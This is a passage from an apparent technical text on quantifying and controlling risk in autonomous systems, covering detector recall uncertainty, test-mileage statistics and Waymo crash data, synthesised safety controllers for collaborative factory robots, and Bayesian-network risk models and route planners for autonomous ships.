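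With only 22 observations, the estimate of recall in fog is imprecise. Under the same statistical model, there is a 95% probability that recall lies between about 10% and 44%. Even the top of that range is far below the pooled figure, so the detector probably does perform worse in fog. But several people can appear in one image, and if one dense patch of fog made the detector miss a whole group, those misses are weaker evidence than the same number of misses in separate images.

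CUBICS can also combine the situations into an overall estimate by weighting each by its likely frequency. For people, this gives the same recall of 0.653 but about 21 times the uncertainty, because it includes doubt about the rare situations and about how often they arise. Engineers can change the weights for a new location. If a tenth of the people near the shuttle appeared in fog at dawn or dusk and the rest on clear days, the expected recall would be 0.61.

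Herd and colleagues suggest improving the detector where recall is low and uncertainty is small, and collecting more data where recall looks adequate but uncertainty is large. They put fog at dawn or dusk in the second group, although its recall of 0.25 is inadequate. They sensibly advise keeping the vehicle out of such conditions or testing in them first.

The estimates depend on assigning each observation to the right situation. When a failure occurs and the vehicle assigns 80% probability to one situation and 20% to another, CUBICS adds 0.8 of a failure to the first situation's count and 0.2 to the second's. To test the effect of wrong assignments, Herd and colleagues relabelled clear-day observations as coming from worse conditions. The estimates for those conditions became too optimistic, especially where there were few genuine observations. They conclude that such mistakes mostly blur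 the differences between situations and do not produce false precision.

The paper's formulas can be misleading for rare situations if the weather labels are wrong. Suppose the vehicle wrongly labels 1% of the people seen on clear days, about 42, as seen in fog at dawn or dusk. The expected recall for fog at dawn or dusk rises from 0.25 to 0.51, and the uncertainty falls from 0.083 to 0.030, because the formula treats the mislabeled people as extra evidence. An engineer would then overestimate both the detector's performance and the reliability of the estimate. A sensible precaution is to check the weather labels by hand in any situation with few observations.

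With very little data, the estimate depends mostly on the assumed starting rate. The test images contained one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. CUBICS gives an expected recall of 0.33 with an uncertainty of 0.67, and an engineer can conclude little from this except that more tests are needed. Situations with so little data become more common as conditions are added, since ten conditions with three values each would create 59,049 situations. CUBICS also gives old observations the same weight as new ones, so its estimates adjust slowly if performance changes. It has no estimate for a situation that nobody has defined.

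### How much testing a low failure rate needs

A detector that misses a third of the people in its test images fails often enough for engineers to measure its recall with a few hundred examples. Serious accidents are so rare that a test may not produce any. A test without failures is still evidence against a high failure rate, because a high rate would probably have caused at least one.

Let p be the chance of failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, engineers need enough trials to make that chance no more than 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

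n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. The 7.5 million collision-free hours for the shuttle fleet's injury budget were calculated with the same rule. If one failure occurs during the test, the required number of trials rises to about 4.7/p.

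*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the calculation to road deaths. The United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the fleet's true death rate were 20% lower than the human rate, it would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing the difference with 95% confidence. If the rate were only 5% lower, it would need 215 billion miles.

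Aircraft engineers knew of this problem more than two decades before Kalra and Paddock wrote about it. Ladkin (2025), in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, regrets that Kalra and Paddock do not mention the earlier aerospace work of Butler and Finelli or Littlewood and Strigini. By the same rule, showing that software fails less than once in a billion flight hours would take three billion hours of failure-free testing.

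Kalra and Paddock concluded that no one could demonstrate safety by test driving before release. Ten years later, Waymo, the largest robotaxi fleet, has nearly reached the first of their figures, but with paying passengers on board. By the end of June 2026, it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. At the old national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance. Even with no deaths, Waymo would fall just short of showing with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that, and it accepts that it has not driven enough for a statistically significant result on deaths. The national rate also covers motorways and motorcycles, so it is a poor comparison for taxis on city streets.

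For less severe outcomes, there is enough data. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same places and adjusts for the districts where its cars drive most:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |

The first row corresponds to about three crashes, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had. With three events, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so chance cannot plausibly explain the difference. The comparison for injuries of any kind is less exact because Waymo has to estimate how many human crashes go unreported, and it assumes that 32% of injury crashes do.

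These are the company's own calculations, although they use public crash reports that others can check. An independent study by the IIHS, a US road safety institute, reached a similar conclusion. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. It excludes duplicate reports and trivial incidents, keeping only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Other robotaxi companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

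Together, the two analyses are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do in the cities they serve. They are not evidence about other companies' cars or about driving in snow, which is rare in all five areas. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, adds that earlier mileage could stop being valid evidence after a software update or a change in the surroundings, and that the human crash rate is hard to estimate precisely.

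### From missed detections to accidents

The detector in the CUBICS test missed 35% of people in single images. A moving vehicle takes many images of the same person, so this figure is not the share of people that a shuttle using the detector would hit. As with the delivery robot's camera at the blind corner, the chance of missing a person in every image depends on whether the errors are independent. Over 20 images, that chance is less than one in a billion if the errors are independent, and 35% if the software detects each person either every time or never.

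The real figure lies somewhere between, and the error rate per image does not show where, because dark clothing, fog or an unusual bicycle can cause the same mistake in one image after another. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) adapts the wrapper to this problem by estimating the uncertainty of an answer that combines several successive measurements. Engineers can also measure how often, per encounter, the software fails to detect a person in time to stop.

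Many of these failures still do no harm. Herd and colleagues point out that missing a nearby pedestrian in full view is more critical than missing someone far away and mostly hidden, yet their count treats the two alike. To get from missed people to collisions, an engineer can multiply four quantities:

collisions per hour = encounters per hour × P(missed until too late) × P(in the shuttle's path) × P(nothing else prevents the collision)

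Suppose the shuttle meets ten pedestrians an hour and fails to detect one in 10,000 of them in time to stop. One in 50 of those missed pedestrians is in its path, and in one out of five such cases neither a second sensor nor the pedestrian prevents the collision. The shuttle would then have 10 × 0.0001 × 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.000004, collisions per hour. Over 100 million hours, that is 400 collisions, more than the 250 with pedestrians and cyclists in the illustrative injury budget.

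Each probability has to apply to the cases that remain after the previous step. The second sensor may prevent most collisions on an ordinary day, but the camera misses people mainly in fog, which can blind a laser scanner too. If nothing else prevents the collision in four out of five of those cases, instead of one in five, the expected number rises from 400 to 1,600, even though neither sensor has become worse. The calculation also covers only people the software misses. A separate estimate is needed for the cyclist in the left-hand lane, whom the software detects but predicts will turn off.

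## Linking each hazard to a mitigating action

Engineers first estimate the risk of each hazard. If they cannot eliminate the hazard through design, they need to specify how the machine will detect it, how it will respond and when it may resume operating.

Gleirscher and Calinescu (2020), in *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots*, link each hazard to a mitigating action for a factory cell at a British company, where a person works next to a robot arm and a spot welder. The person puts a part on a shared workbench, and the robot carries it to the welder, helps to weld it and brings it back. A separate program, the safety controller, slows or stops the machines when somebody is in danger.

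### Where mitigating actions work

Mitigating actions can work at three points on the way to an injury:

| What the action does | Examples in a factory |
|---|---|
| Prevents the hazard | A fence; a gate switch that keeps the robot off while the gate is open; control software that engineers have checked for errors |
| Prevents an accident once the hazard exists | A robot that slows down as a person approaches, or stands still while somebody is in the shared space |
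| Reduces the harm | Lightweight parts, soft surfaces and limits on force; an emergency stop |

Some actions fit more than one row. Gleirscher and Calinescu list the emergency stop as a way to reduce harm, but it prevents the accident if the arm stops before reaching the person. Slowing the delivery robot at a blind corner can also prevent a collision or reduce the harm from one.

Fences and soft surfaces work without electronics. Many of the other mitigating actions work only if a sensor detects a person and the software responds in time. Engineers still need these actions because a fence also keeps out people who have to work with the robot.

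ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, recommends four modes of operation:

- In a *monitored stop*, the robot keeps its power on but does not move while a person is in the shared space.
- In *hand guiding*, the robot moves only when a person pushes or pulls it.
- In *speed and separation monitoring*, the robot continuously adapts its speed to its distance from the person.
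- In *power and force limiting*, the robot may touch a person, but only gently.

### A response for each hazard

An earlier safety analysis had given the cell a laser range finder near the welder and a light barrier at the workbench. Both triggered an emergency stop if somebody came too close while the machines were working. Gleirscher and Calinescu instead specified a different response for each hazard:

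| Hazard | Response | When normal work resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Person and robot use the workbench at the same time | Robot makes a monitored stop | Person has left the workbench |
| Person reaches onto the workbench while the robot is elsewhere | Robot limits its power and force if it brings a part to the bench | Person has left the workbench |
| Person is in the protected area while the robot or welder is active | Welder switches off; robot adapts its speed to the distance | Person has left and acknowledged a warning |
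| Person is close to the welding point while the robot and welder are working | Welder switches off; robot makes a monitored stop | Person has left and somebody has reset the system |

The robot no longer stops when a person steps into the protected area but stays away from the welder. This saves production time, but the robot keeps moving with somebody nearby, so the range finder has to distinguish reliably between "near" and "close".

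### Risk factors

Gleirscher calls the model of a single hazard and its response a risk factor. He described an early version for cars in *Run-Time Risk Mitigation in Automated Vehicles* (2017). A risk factor has three main phases: inactive, active and mitigated. At the welder, the hazard is inactive while nobody is near and becomes active when a person comes close to the working machines. It is mitigated once the controller has stopped the machines and the person has moved away. It becomes inactive again when normal work resumes, but if the person comes back too early, it returns to active.

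An active hazard can also lead to an accident, such as a spark burning the person or the arm hitting them. The model includes a separate route for hazards that the sensors miss, because the controller cannot respond to them. Some factors cannot return to the inactive phase without outside help. In the car model, for example, an airbag reduces the harm from a collision, but the car then needs repair.

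For the person close to the welder, the entry contains:

| Part of the risk factor | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Detection condition | The range finder reads "close" during welding |
| Mitigating action | Stop the robot and welder, and tell the person to leave |
| Condition for resuming | The person has left the protected area |
| Probability of an accident | 20% if the controller misses the hazard or responds too late |
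| Severity | 5 |

Engineers can take much of this information from analyses they already do. They can use HAZOP to identify the hazards in each activity, such as welding or exchanging parts, and human errors, such as entering the cell at the wrong time. FMEA and fault trees show how sensors and motors can fail. A fault tree starts with an accident and works backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it. Engineers can estimate the probability of an accident from observations, experiments or accident statistics.

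The same methods help establish how hazards depend on one another. Analysts can use FMEA to confirm that one factor causes another, and a fault tree to confirm that one factor requires another. In the car model, for example, a collision requires a near-collision first. Gleirscher calls a set of risk factors with these dependencies a risk structure, and developed the underlying theory in *Risk Structures* (2019).

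The dependencies make the model much smaller. The largest version of the factory model has seven factors, some for hazards and some for accidents. Each factor has three phases, so they could combine in 3⁷, or 2,187, ways, but only 122 combinations remain after the engineers rule out those they consider impossible.

### Multiplying the probabilities

In the factory model, there is a 10% chance that the operator enters the cell despite knowing that the robot and welder are active, and a 5% chance that the range finder fails to register the entry. If the controller does not handle the hazard, the chance of an accident is 20%.

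Multiplying these numbers gives a rough illustration of the risk, and not a result of the study. Suppose that everyone who enters walks up to the welder, and that the controller always responds in time if the range finder works. The chance of an accident is then

0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.001

or one in 1,000 for each occasion on which the operator might enter. Without the range finder it would be 0.10 × 0.20, or one in 50.

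The total depends heavily on the assumption about timing. If the controller responds too late to one in ten of the hazards it detects, the late responses add 0.10 × 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.20, or 0.0019, and the total nearly triples. A faster response would then reduce the total more than a better sensor would.

Gleirscher and Calinescu could not collect data from a factory, so the probabilities are their best guesses. *YAP* (Gleirscher, 2020), a guide to the software they used, models the same cell with a 20% chance of wrongful entry and a 5% chance of an accident, which would halve the illustrative result to one in 2,000. Even that is probably far too high for a real factory. If the operator had 200 opportunities to enter during a shift, there would be an accident every ten shifts. The guesses may still be good enough for comparing two controllers, if engineers check whether the better one stays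 better when the numbers change. The probabilities also stay fixed while the cell operates, whereas an online risk model would update the risk from current observations.

### From risk factors to a controller

A hazard can have several possible responses, and each has a different cost. Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues (2022), in *Verified Synthesis of Optimal Safety Controllers for Human-Robot Collaboration*, scored three for the person close to the welder. Lower numbers are better, and the nuisance scores are for a warning at standard intensity:

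| Response | Disruption to production | Nuisance to the operator | Effort (wear, maintenance, energy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop with a visual warning | 9 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Monitored stop with a visual warning | 7.5 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Emergency stop with a visual warning and a sound | 10 | 9 | 5 |

None of the responses is best on all three scores. The monitored stop disrupts production least, but the emergency stop with only a visual warning is less of a nuisance and takes less effort.

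The best choice may also depend on what else is happening in the cell, so engineers need a model of the whole process. YAP helps them build one as a Markov decision process. Each state records where the person and the robot are, what the sensors read, which mode the robot is in and which phase each hazard is in. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. For example, when the operator enters the cell, there is a 95% chance that the range finder will read "near" and a 5% chance that its reading will not change.

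A policy is a rule that selects an action in every state. Engineers give the actions scores for production, risk, nuisance and so on, and PRISM, a program for analysing such models, searches for the policy with the best expected total. They can, for example, ask for the policy π that maximises

E[Σₜ production(sₜ, π(sₜ))]

subject to

E[Σₜ risk(sₜ, π(sₜ))] ≤ r

Here sₜ is the state at step *t*, E is the average over random outcomes, and r is the most risk the engineers will accept. The policy should produce as much as possible without exceeding r. Engineers can instead look for all the Pareto-optimal policies, which cannot be improved on one score without getting worse on another.

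YAP must also handle hazards that require different responses at the same time. For example, the robot may have made a monitored stop because somebody is at the workbench when a second hazard requires speed and separation monitoring. If the controller switched to that mode, the robot could start moving again next to the person. To prevent this, engineers score each change of mode by how much it raises or lowers the risk. A mitigating action can change the mode only if the change does not raise the risk, so the robot stays still.

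PRISM can then check every path through the model to determine whether the controller eventually deals with each hazard it detects, whether the cell can finish its work afterwards, and whether the probability of an accident stays below a limit.

### Which goals led to accidents

Gleirscher and Calinescu built seven versions of the model. The first contained only the hazard at the welder, and each later version added another hazard or accident. The number of states grew from 322 to about 22,000, but each search still took less than a minute.

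They searched for policies with three different goals and measured what they call conditional accident freedom. This is the probability that the cell gets from a hazardous state back to a safe one without an accident. They calculated it for each hazardous state that could occur under the policy and took the average:

| Goal of the search | Versions with 100% accident freedom | Lowest average in any version |
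|---|---|---|
| Best effort and nuisance scores for the controller | 6 of 7 | 98% |
| Greatest use of the controller's ability to reduce risk, while finishing the work | 4 of 7 | 29% |
| Highest production, while finishing the work | 3 of 7 | 71% |

With the second and third goals, some versions contained a hazardous state from which an accident was certain.

The search for the greatest risk reduction led to so many accidents because a policy in this model selects actions for the operator and the machines as well as for the controller. The controller can reduce risk often only if people keep getting into danger, so the search favours policies in which the operator does so. Gleirscher and Calinescu chose this goal deliberately, to approximate the worst behaviour of the people and machines around the controller. The production goal has a simpler problem in that it does not reward avoiding an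 accident.

The first goal gives scores only to the controller's own actions, so the controller tends to act before the operator can do anything else. Gleirscher and Calinescu defend this by arguing that a controller is usually much faster than a person. That is reasonable for the electronics, but a heavy arm also needs time to stop.

The figure of 100% partly reflects the assumption that the controller acts first, and Gleirscher and Calinescu acknowledge that high accident freedom does not prove that the controller is effective. They also measure only from states in which the sensors have already detected a hazard, which leaves out the 5% of entries that the range finder misses. When a search found several equally good policies, they examined only the first on the list, which may help explain why the average for the production goal jumped between 71% and 100% as they added hazards.

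The results still show why the risk limit has to be part of the search. An engineer who asks only for high production may get a controller that tolerates accidents.

### Tests in simulated work cells

In the 2022 version of the factory model, Gleirscher and colleagues made the controller and the other participants take turns. The controller can now respond after every action by the person, the robot or the welder. This removes the competition for the next move from the model, but a real controller must be fast enough to justify the turn-taking assumption. If it checks hazards one after another, each additional hazard makes the checking cycle longer.

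Gleirscher and colleagues also translated the chosen policy into a program and connected it to a digital twin, a simulation that can exchange data with the physical machines. The translation needs its own test because PRISM checks only the model. The model has only four places where a person can be, for example, while a real person can stand anywhere in the cell. The researchers therefore varied when the simulated operator entered and how close the operator came, recorded what happened, and used a second program to check the recordings against timed rules, such as one requiring the controller to become active within a set time after the sensors indicate a hazard. They did not test the controller in the physical cell, partly because the Covid-19 pandemic limited their access to a replica in a Sheffield laboratory.

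Stefanakos, Calinescu and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Controller Synthesis for a Mobile Manufacturing Cobot*, applied a similar method to a robot arm on a wheeled base. The robot carries parts between machines in a research workshop in Sheffield, where an operator walks between the same machines. If a hazard arises while the robot is travelling, it has three possible responses, which the researchers scored for delay and remaining risk:

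| Response | Delay | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 20 | 0 |
| Take a detour | 15 | 1 |
| Slow down | 13 | 2 |

Each controller setting determines how often the controller uses each response. If it stops half the time and slows down the other half, the average delay is 16.5 and the average risk is 1. Always taking a detour is better because it has the same risk and a shorter delay. The researchers compared 456,976 settings in just under an hour on a laptop and kept the Pareto-optimal ones.

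The choice between stopping, taking a detour and slowing down depends on how many points of delay a manager would accept to avoid one point of risk. If that number is λ, each response can be scored as its delay plus λ times its risk, with lower scores being better. The scores are 20 for stopping, 15 + λ for a detour and 13 + 2λ for slowing down. Slowing down is therefore best if λ is below 2, a detour if it is between 2 and 5, and stopping if it is above 5. The manager only needs to know which of these ranges λ falls in.

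The scores are less certain because Stefanakos and colleagues assumed the values for risk and for the probability of each hazard, although they note that cameras or wearable sensors could supply real data. A risk of 0 for stopping is also optimistic, since a mitigating action can itself cause harm, as when somebody falls over a delivery robot that has stopped suddenly.

In a digital twin test of one setting, the simulated operator joined the robot at a polishing machine, and the controller ordered the robot to stop. The robot stood still while the operator inspected the part. Seven seconds after the operator finished, the controller allowed the robot to resume, and the robot and operator returned to their starting positions.

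This run shows that the stop and the return to work can function together in one scenario. It provides little evidence about reaction time. According to the published log, the operator reached the machine 14 seconds before the controller ordered the stop, and the robot was idle throughout. That delay would have been far too long if the arm had been moving. Stefanakos and colleagues planned to test the controller on the physical robot next.

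### Hazards without a response

The controller can respond only to hazards that somebody has entered in the model. In *Risk Structures*, Gleirscher describes two ways to treat the remaining situations. Engineers can allow everything at first and mark situations as dangerous when they find a reason to, or they can forbid everything at first and gradually mark situations as safe. He takes the first approach, so the machine carries on as normal in any situation that nobody has considered.

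A listed hazard can still lack a response if the engineers have ruled out the circumstances in which it occurs. The 2022 factory model has only one operator, who cannot be at the workbench and the welder at once. Its rule for detecting a person close to the welder therefore applies only when the workbench hazard is not active. If a visitor walked up to the welder while it was on and the operator was at the workbench with the robot, the controller would stop the robot to protect the operator but might not switch off the welder.

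PRISM would not detect this problem because the model contains no visitor. An engineer could add a second person to the model, or have the controller switch everything off whenever the sensors detect people in two places. Forbidding everything at first would also protect the visitor, but Gleirscher warns that this can be too restrictive, since the robot could do nothing until engineers had shown that some situations were safe.

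## Calculating risk while the system operates

In the factory model, the probabilities stay the same throughout the shift. Constant probabilities would be a poor approximation for a ship, because fog, a narrow channel or a fishing boat that changes course can raise the risk within minutes. An online risk model recalculates the risk from current observations while the system operates, so the system can slow down or change route. Researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology have developed several of these models for autonomous ships.

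### Bayesian networks

Most of the ship models are Bayesian networks, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised in 1985. According to *Survey of Bayesian Network Applications to Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles (IAVs)* (Díaz de León Torres, Molina and Campoy, 2019), Pearl intended them to model how people combine information from several sources into a coherent interpretation.

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node stands for a variable, such as visibility, and each arrow runs from one variable (the parent) to another that it directly influences (the child). The arrows cannot form a loop. Each node has a table that gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of its parents' states.

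Suppose a network has three nodes in a row: fog, late detection of another vessel, and passing too close to it. There is fog in 10% of encounters. The ship detects the other vessel late in 20% of encounters in fog and 2% of those in clear weather. It then passes too close in 10% of cases after a late detection and 0.1% after an early one. Before anyone checks the weather, the probabilities are

P(late) = 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.038

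P(too close) = 0.038 × 0.10 + 0.962 × 0.001 ≈ 0.005

If a sensor then reports fog, the chance of a late detection becomes 20% and the chance of passing too close rises to about 2.1%, compared with 0.3% in clear weather. The calculation can also infer fog from a late detection. If the visibility sensor is broken and the ship has just detected a vessel late, the probability of fog rises from 10% to 0.020/0.038, or 53%.

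### From unsafe commands to nodes

Somebody has to decide which nodes the network needs. In *Towards supervisory risk control of autonomous ships*, Utne, Rokseth and colleagues propose taking them from an STPA. They work through the case of an unmanned ship with a supervisor on shore, whose guidance system changes the planned route to avoid obstacles. Each result of the STPA becomes a node:

| Result of the STPA | Place in the network | Example |
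|---|---|---|
| Hazard | End node | Ship does not keep a safe distance from obstacles |
| Unsafe control action | Parent of the end node | New route would bring an obstacle too close |
| Scenario | Parent of the unsafe control action or of another scenario | Guidance system wrongly predicts what another vessel will do |
| Cause of the scenario | Input node | Heavy traffic; other vessel does not signal its intentions |

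The arrows show dependencies that a list of causes would leave out. Heavy traffic makes other vessels harder to predict, makes the ship more likely to miss one, and leaves fewer safe routes. The network has a single node for traffic with arrows to all three scenarios, so their probabilities rise together. Scenarios can also influence one another. If the ship misclassifies an iceberg as a cargo ship, its guidance system may predict that the iceberg will give way. Utne and colleagues therefore connect the node for classifying obstacles to the node for predicting their behaviour.

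The engineers then decide which input nodes the ship can measure during the voyage, which need historical data or expert judgement, and how often to update each one.

Utne and colleagues define the states of the nodes, such as low, medium and high traffic density, but do not fill in the probabilities or validate the network. The node for the unsafe route alone would need probabilities for 162 combinations of its five parents' states. The node for predicting another vessel's behaviour would need them for 8,748 combinations if engineers connected all its listed causes directly. Accident records cannot cover that many combinations, so most of the probabilities would have to come from experts or a formula. The network also covers only one unsafe control action, and a complete model would need to include the others.

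Engineers can also start from other kinds of hazard analysis. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses bow-tie diagrams, which have a hazardous event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The researchers calculated how risk changed for a simulated car and a simulated underwater vehicle. The network of Utne and colleagues covers only the left side of a bow tie, so it can estimate how likely the ship is to get too close to an obstacle, but not how bad a collision would be.

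Like the hazard analysis it comes from, the network leaves out anything the analysts did not think of, such as drifting fishing nets.

### Letting the ship control its own risk

Utne and colleagues use the term supervisory risk control for a system that assesses and controls its own risk during operation, a job that a human operator does on less autonomous ships. The risk model belongs in the top layer of the ship's control system, which plans the voyage. Lower layers turn the plan into a route and then into commands for the propellers and rudder.

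The controller can use the model to calculate the current risk, or it can simulate the next part of the voyage and calculate the risk of each possible action. It then weighs the risk against other factors, such as fuel use and delay, because minimising risk alone might mean the ship never leaves port.

*Supervisory Risk Control of Autonomous Surface Ships* (2022) describes a controller that selects which machinery to run, which control mode to use and how fast to go. In a case study, the controller adjusted all three as conditions changed along a route.

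In *Development and testing of a risk-based control system for autonomous ships*, Johansen, Blindheim and colleagues (2023) tested a controller that uses an electronic chart and a network derived from an STPA. They found that its speed and manoeuvring were similar to those recorded for a crewed ship on two coastal routes. They also used formal verification to check the control system against safety and performance requirements.

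The similarity is encouraging because an experienced crew knows things about a coast that may be missing from the network, but it is weaker evidence that the calculated risks are correct. A controller with inaccurate probabilities could still slow down in the same narrow channels as the crew, and two routes are unlikely to include many of the rare situations in which ships have accidents.

### Adding a limit to a route planner

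A route planner has to compare the risk at thousands of points the ship might pass through. *Risk-Aware Obstacle Avoidance Algorithm for Real-Time Applications* (Kaya, Gezer and colleagues, 2026) combines a Bayesian network with RRT\*, a search method that builds a tree of possible routes from the ship's position. RRT\* repeatedly picks a random point in open water, extends the tree towards it, and reconnects nearby branches if that improves a route.

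In this version, the cost combined the length of the route with the probability of a collision or grounding. The researchers ran 50 simulated trials for each of several weights:

| Weight on distance | Average length | Average probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 141.6 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 118.1 | 4% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 115.0 | 5% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 111.4 | 9% | 51% |
| 0.9 | 109.0 | 15% | 51% |

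The safest routes were 30% longer than the shortest ones. With a weight of 0.3, the average probability was 4%, but in at least one trial the planner chose a route with a probability of 50%. Risk was only one term in the cost function, so no level of risk could rule out a route. The cost function also ignored severity, so a scratched hull counted the same as a sinking.

Gezer and colleagues' later planner adds severity and a risk acceptance limit, the highest risk the planner may accept at any point. Its network supplies the probabilities for the four-part risk description. The inputs include the water depth, the distance to the shore, and how soon and how closely another vessel will pass. The planner calculates these inputs for each point at the time the ship would reach it. At 3 metres per second, for example, the ship reaches a point 600 metres along its route after 200 seconds, so the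 planner uses the other vessels' predicted positions at that time. The risk at a given point therefore depends on the route, because the route affects when the ship arrives.

Gezer and colleagues generate each table with a formula to avoid filling in thousands of entries by hand. They choose a weight for how strongly each parent influences the child and a variance for how uncertain that influence is.

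### From probabilities to a yes or no

For each point, the network gives the probability of five severity levels for a collision and for a grounding. The weights in this table are the planner's, while the probabilities are invented to illustrate the calculation:

| Severity level | Examples | Weight | Collision | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No accident, or light contact without damage | 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
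| Marginal | Cosmetic damage | 4 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Moderate | Damaged rudder, minor injuries | 16 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Critical | Hull breach, serious injuries | 64 | 0.015 | 0.10 |
| Catastrophic | Deaths, loss of the ship | 256 | 0.005 | 0.10 |

The planner multiplies each probability by its weight, adds the results and divides by 256, the largest weight. This gives an index between 0 and 1 for each hazardous event:

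collision = (0.05 × 4 + 0.03 × 16 + 0.015 × 64 + 0.005 × 256) / 256 = 2.92 / 256 ≈ 0.011

grounding = 0.10 × (4 + 16 + 64 + 256) / 256 = 34 / 256 ≈ 0.133

It then combines the two indices into one:

r = 1 − (1 − 0.011) × (1 − 0.133) ≈ 0.143

The limit is 0.15, so the planner accepts the point. Suppose the probability of a catastrophic grounding is 0.11 instead of 0.10, and the probability of a negligible outcome is 0.59 instead of 0.60. The grounding index rises to 0.143 and the combined index to 0.153, so the planner rejects the point. If the extra 0.01 had gone to marginal damage, the combined index would still have rounded to 0.143.

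The planner checks up to three points on each segment of a route and rejects the segment if any point is above the limit. If the indices were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.20, the planner would reject the segment even though their average is only 0.08.

The planner looks for the remaining route with the lowest total cost. With the published settings, and leaving out a penalty for turning, each metre adds 0.1 + 90r to the cost, where r is the metre's index. A metre with an index of 0.01 adds 1.0, ten times as much as a metre with an index of zero, so the planner would accept a zero-index detour almost ten times as long to avoid it.

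### What a limit of 0.15 allows

The limit is less strict than it looks. A point with a 14% chance of a catastrophic grounding, and no chance of any other harm, has an index of 0.14 and passes. A moderate accident has an index of only 16/256, or 0.0625, even if it is certain. If the network predicted both a moderate collision and a moderate grounding with certainty, the combined index would be 1 − (1 − 0.0625)², or 0.121, and the planner would still accept the point.

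The cost would normally keep the ship away from such places, because a metre with an index of 0.143 has about 130 times the cost of a metre with an index of zero. But if every available route is dangerous, only the limit can make the planner reject them all. Engineers could lower that limit or add a separate one on the probability of a catastrophic outcome.

They would also need to find out what the probabilities mean in practice. Gezer and colleagues set the network's weights themselves and did not calibrate it to accident data. They say its results are for comparing places and are not accident frequencies, so nobody can tell whether an index of 0.15 would satisfy society's acceptance criteria. The limit also applies to each point separately, so a route with a hundred points at 0.14 passes just as a route with one does.

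The evidence so far comes from a simulation of a ship entering the harbour of Kristiansund in Norway through a narrow passage with shallow water on both sides. Other vessels kept a constant course and speed. The planner does not include the international rules for preventing collisions at sea, so it may pass another vessel on the side the rules forbid. If several vessels are nearby, it bases the encounter data only on the one that will come closest. It can also miss a small dangerous area between its sample points, which are 50 metres apart on a 150-metre segment.

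The planner was fast enough in the simulation. One risk calculation took about 0.19 milliseconds. The ship takes 16.7 seconds to travel 50 metres, the length of one step in the search, and the next plan has to be ready by then. That leaves time for about 88,000 calculations. The number of calculations grows with the square of the number of nodes in the search tree, because each new node has more neighbours to compare. The planner could use about 1,640 nodes in that time. A risk model that took four times as long would halve that number, so engineers must choose between a more detailed risk model and a more thorough search.

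The planner saves the network's results for every node, including the nodes it rejects. A supervisor on shore can use these results as a map that shows whether a dangerous area has a high risk of grounding, collision or both.

### Averages and worst outcomes

The index for each event is an average, so it can hide a small chance of disaster. If the outcome is otherwise negligible, a 16% chance of a critical grounding and a 4% chance of a catastrophic one both give an index of 0.04. Many people would consider the catastrophic grounding the worse risk because the ship could be lost.

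Two other measures focus on the worst outcomes. Value at risk is the level of harm at the edge of the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average harm within those worst cases. The planner's severity weights give the following values:

| Measure | 16% chance of critical harm | 4% chance of catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 10.24 | 10.24 |
| Value at risk, worst 5% | 64 | 0 |
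| CVaR, worst 5% | 64 | 204.8 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 51.2 | 51.2 |

For the 4% chance of catastrophe, the value at risk is zero because 96% of the outcomes are negligible, so the measure does not reflect the catastrophe. The CVaR averages the worst five cases in a hundred, which are four catastrophes and one negligible outcome, giving (4 × 256 + 0) / 5, or 204.8.

The result depends on how many cases count as the worst, so engineers still have to decide how cautious the machine should be. With the worst 20%, the two risks look the same again. *Safe Navigation in Uncertain Crowded Environments Using Risk Adaptive CVaR Barrier Functions* (2025) explains that CVaR equals the ordinary average if all cases count.

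*RCSP* (2026) uses CVaR in a planner for robots that move among people or other obstacles. The planner generates many possible futures and tries each speed and direction in all of them. It scores each combination by its average progress towards the goal minus λ times the CVaR of the risk. A larger λ makes the robot more cautious.

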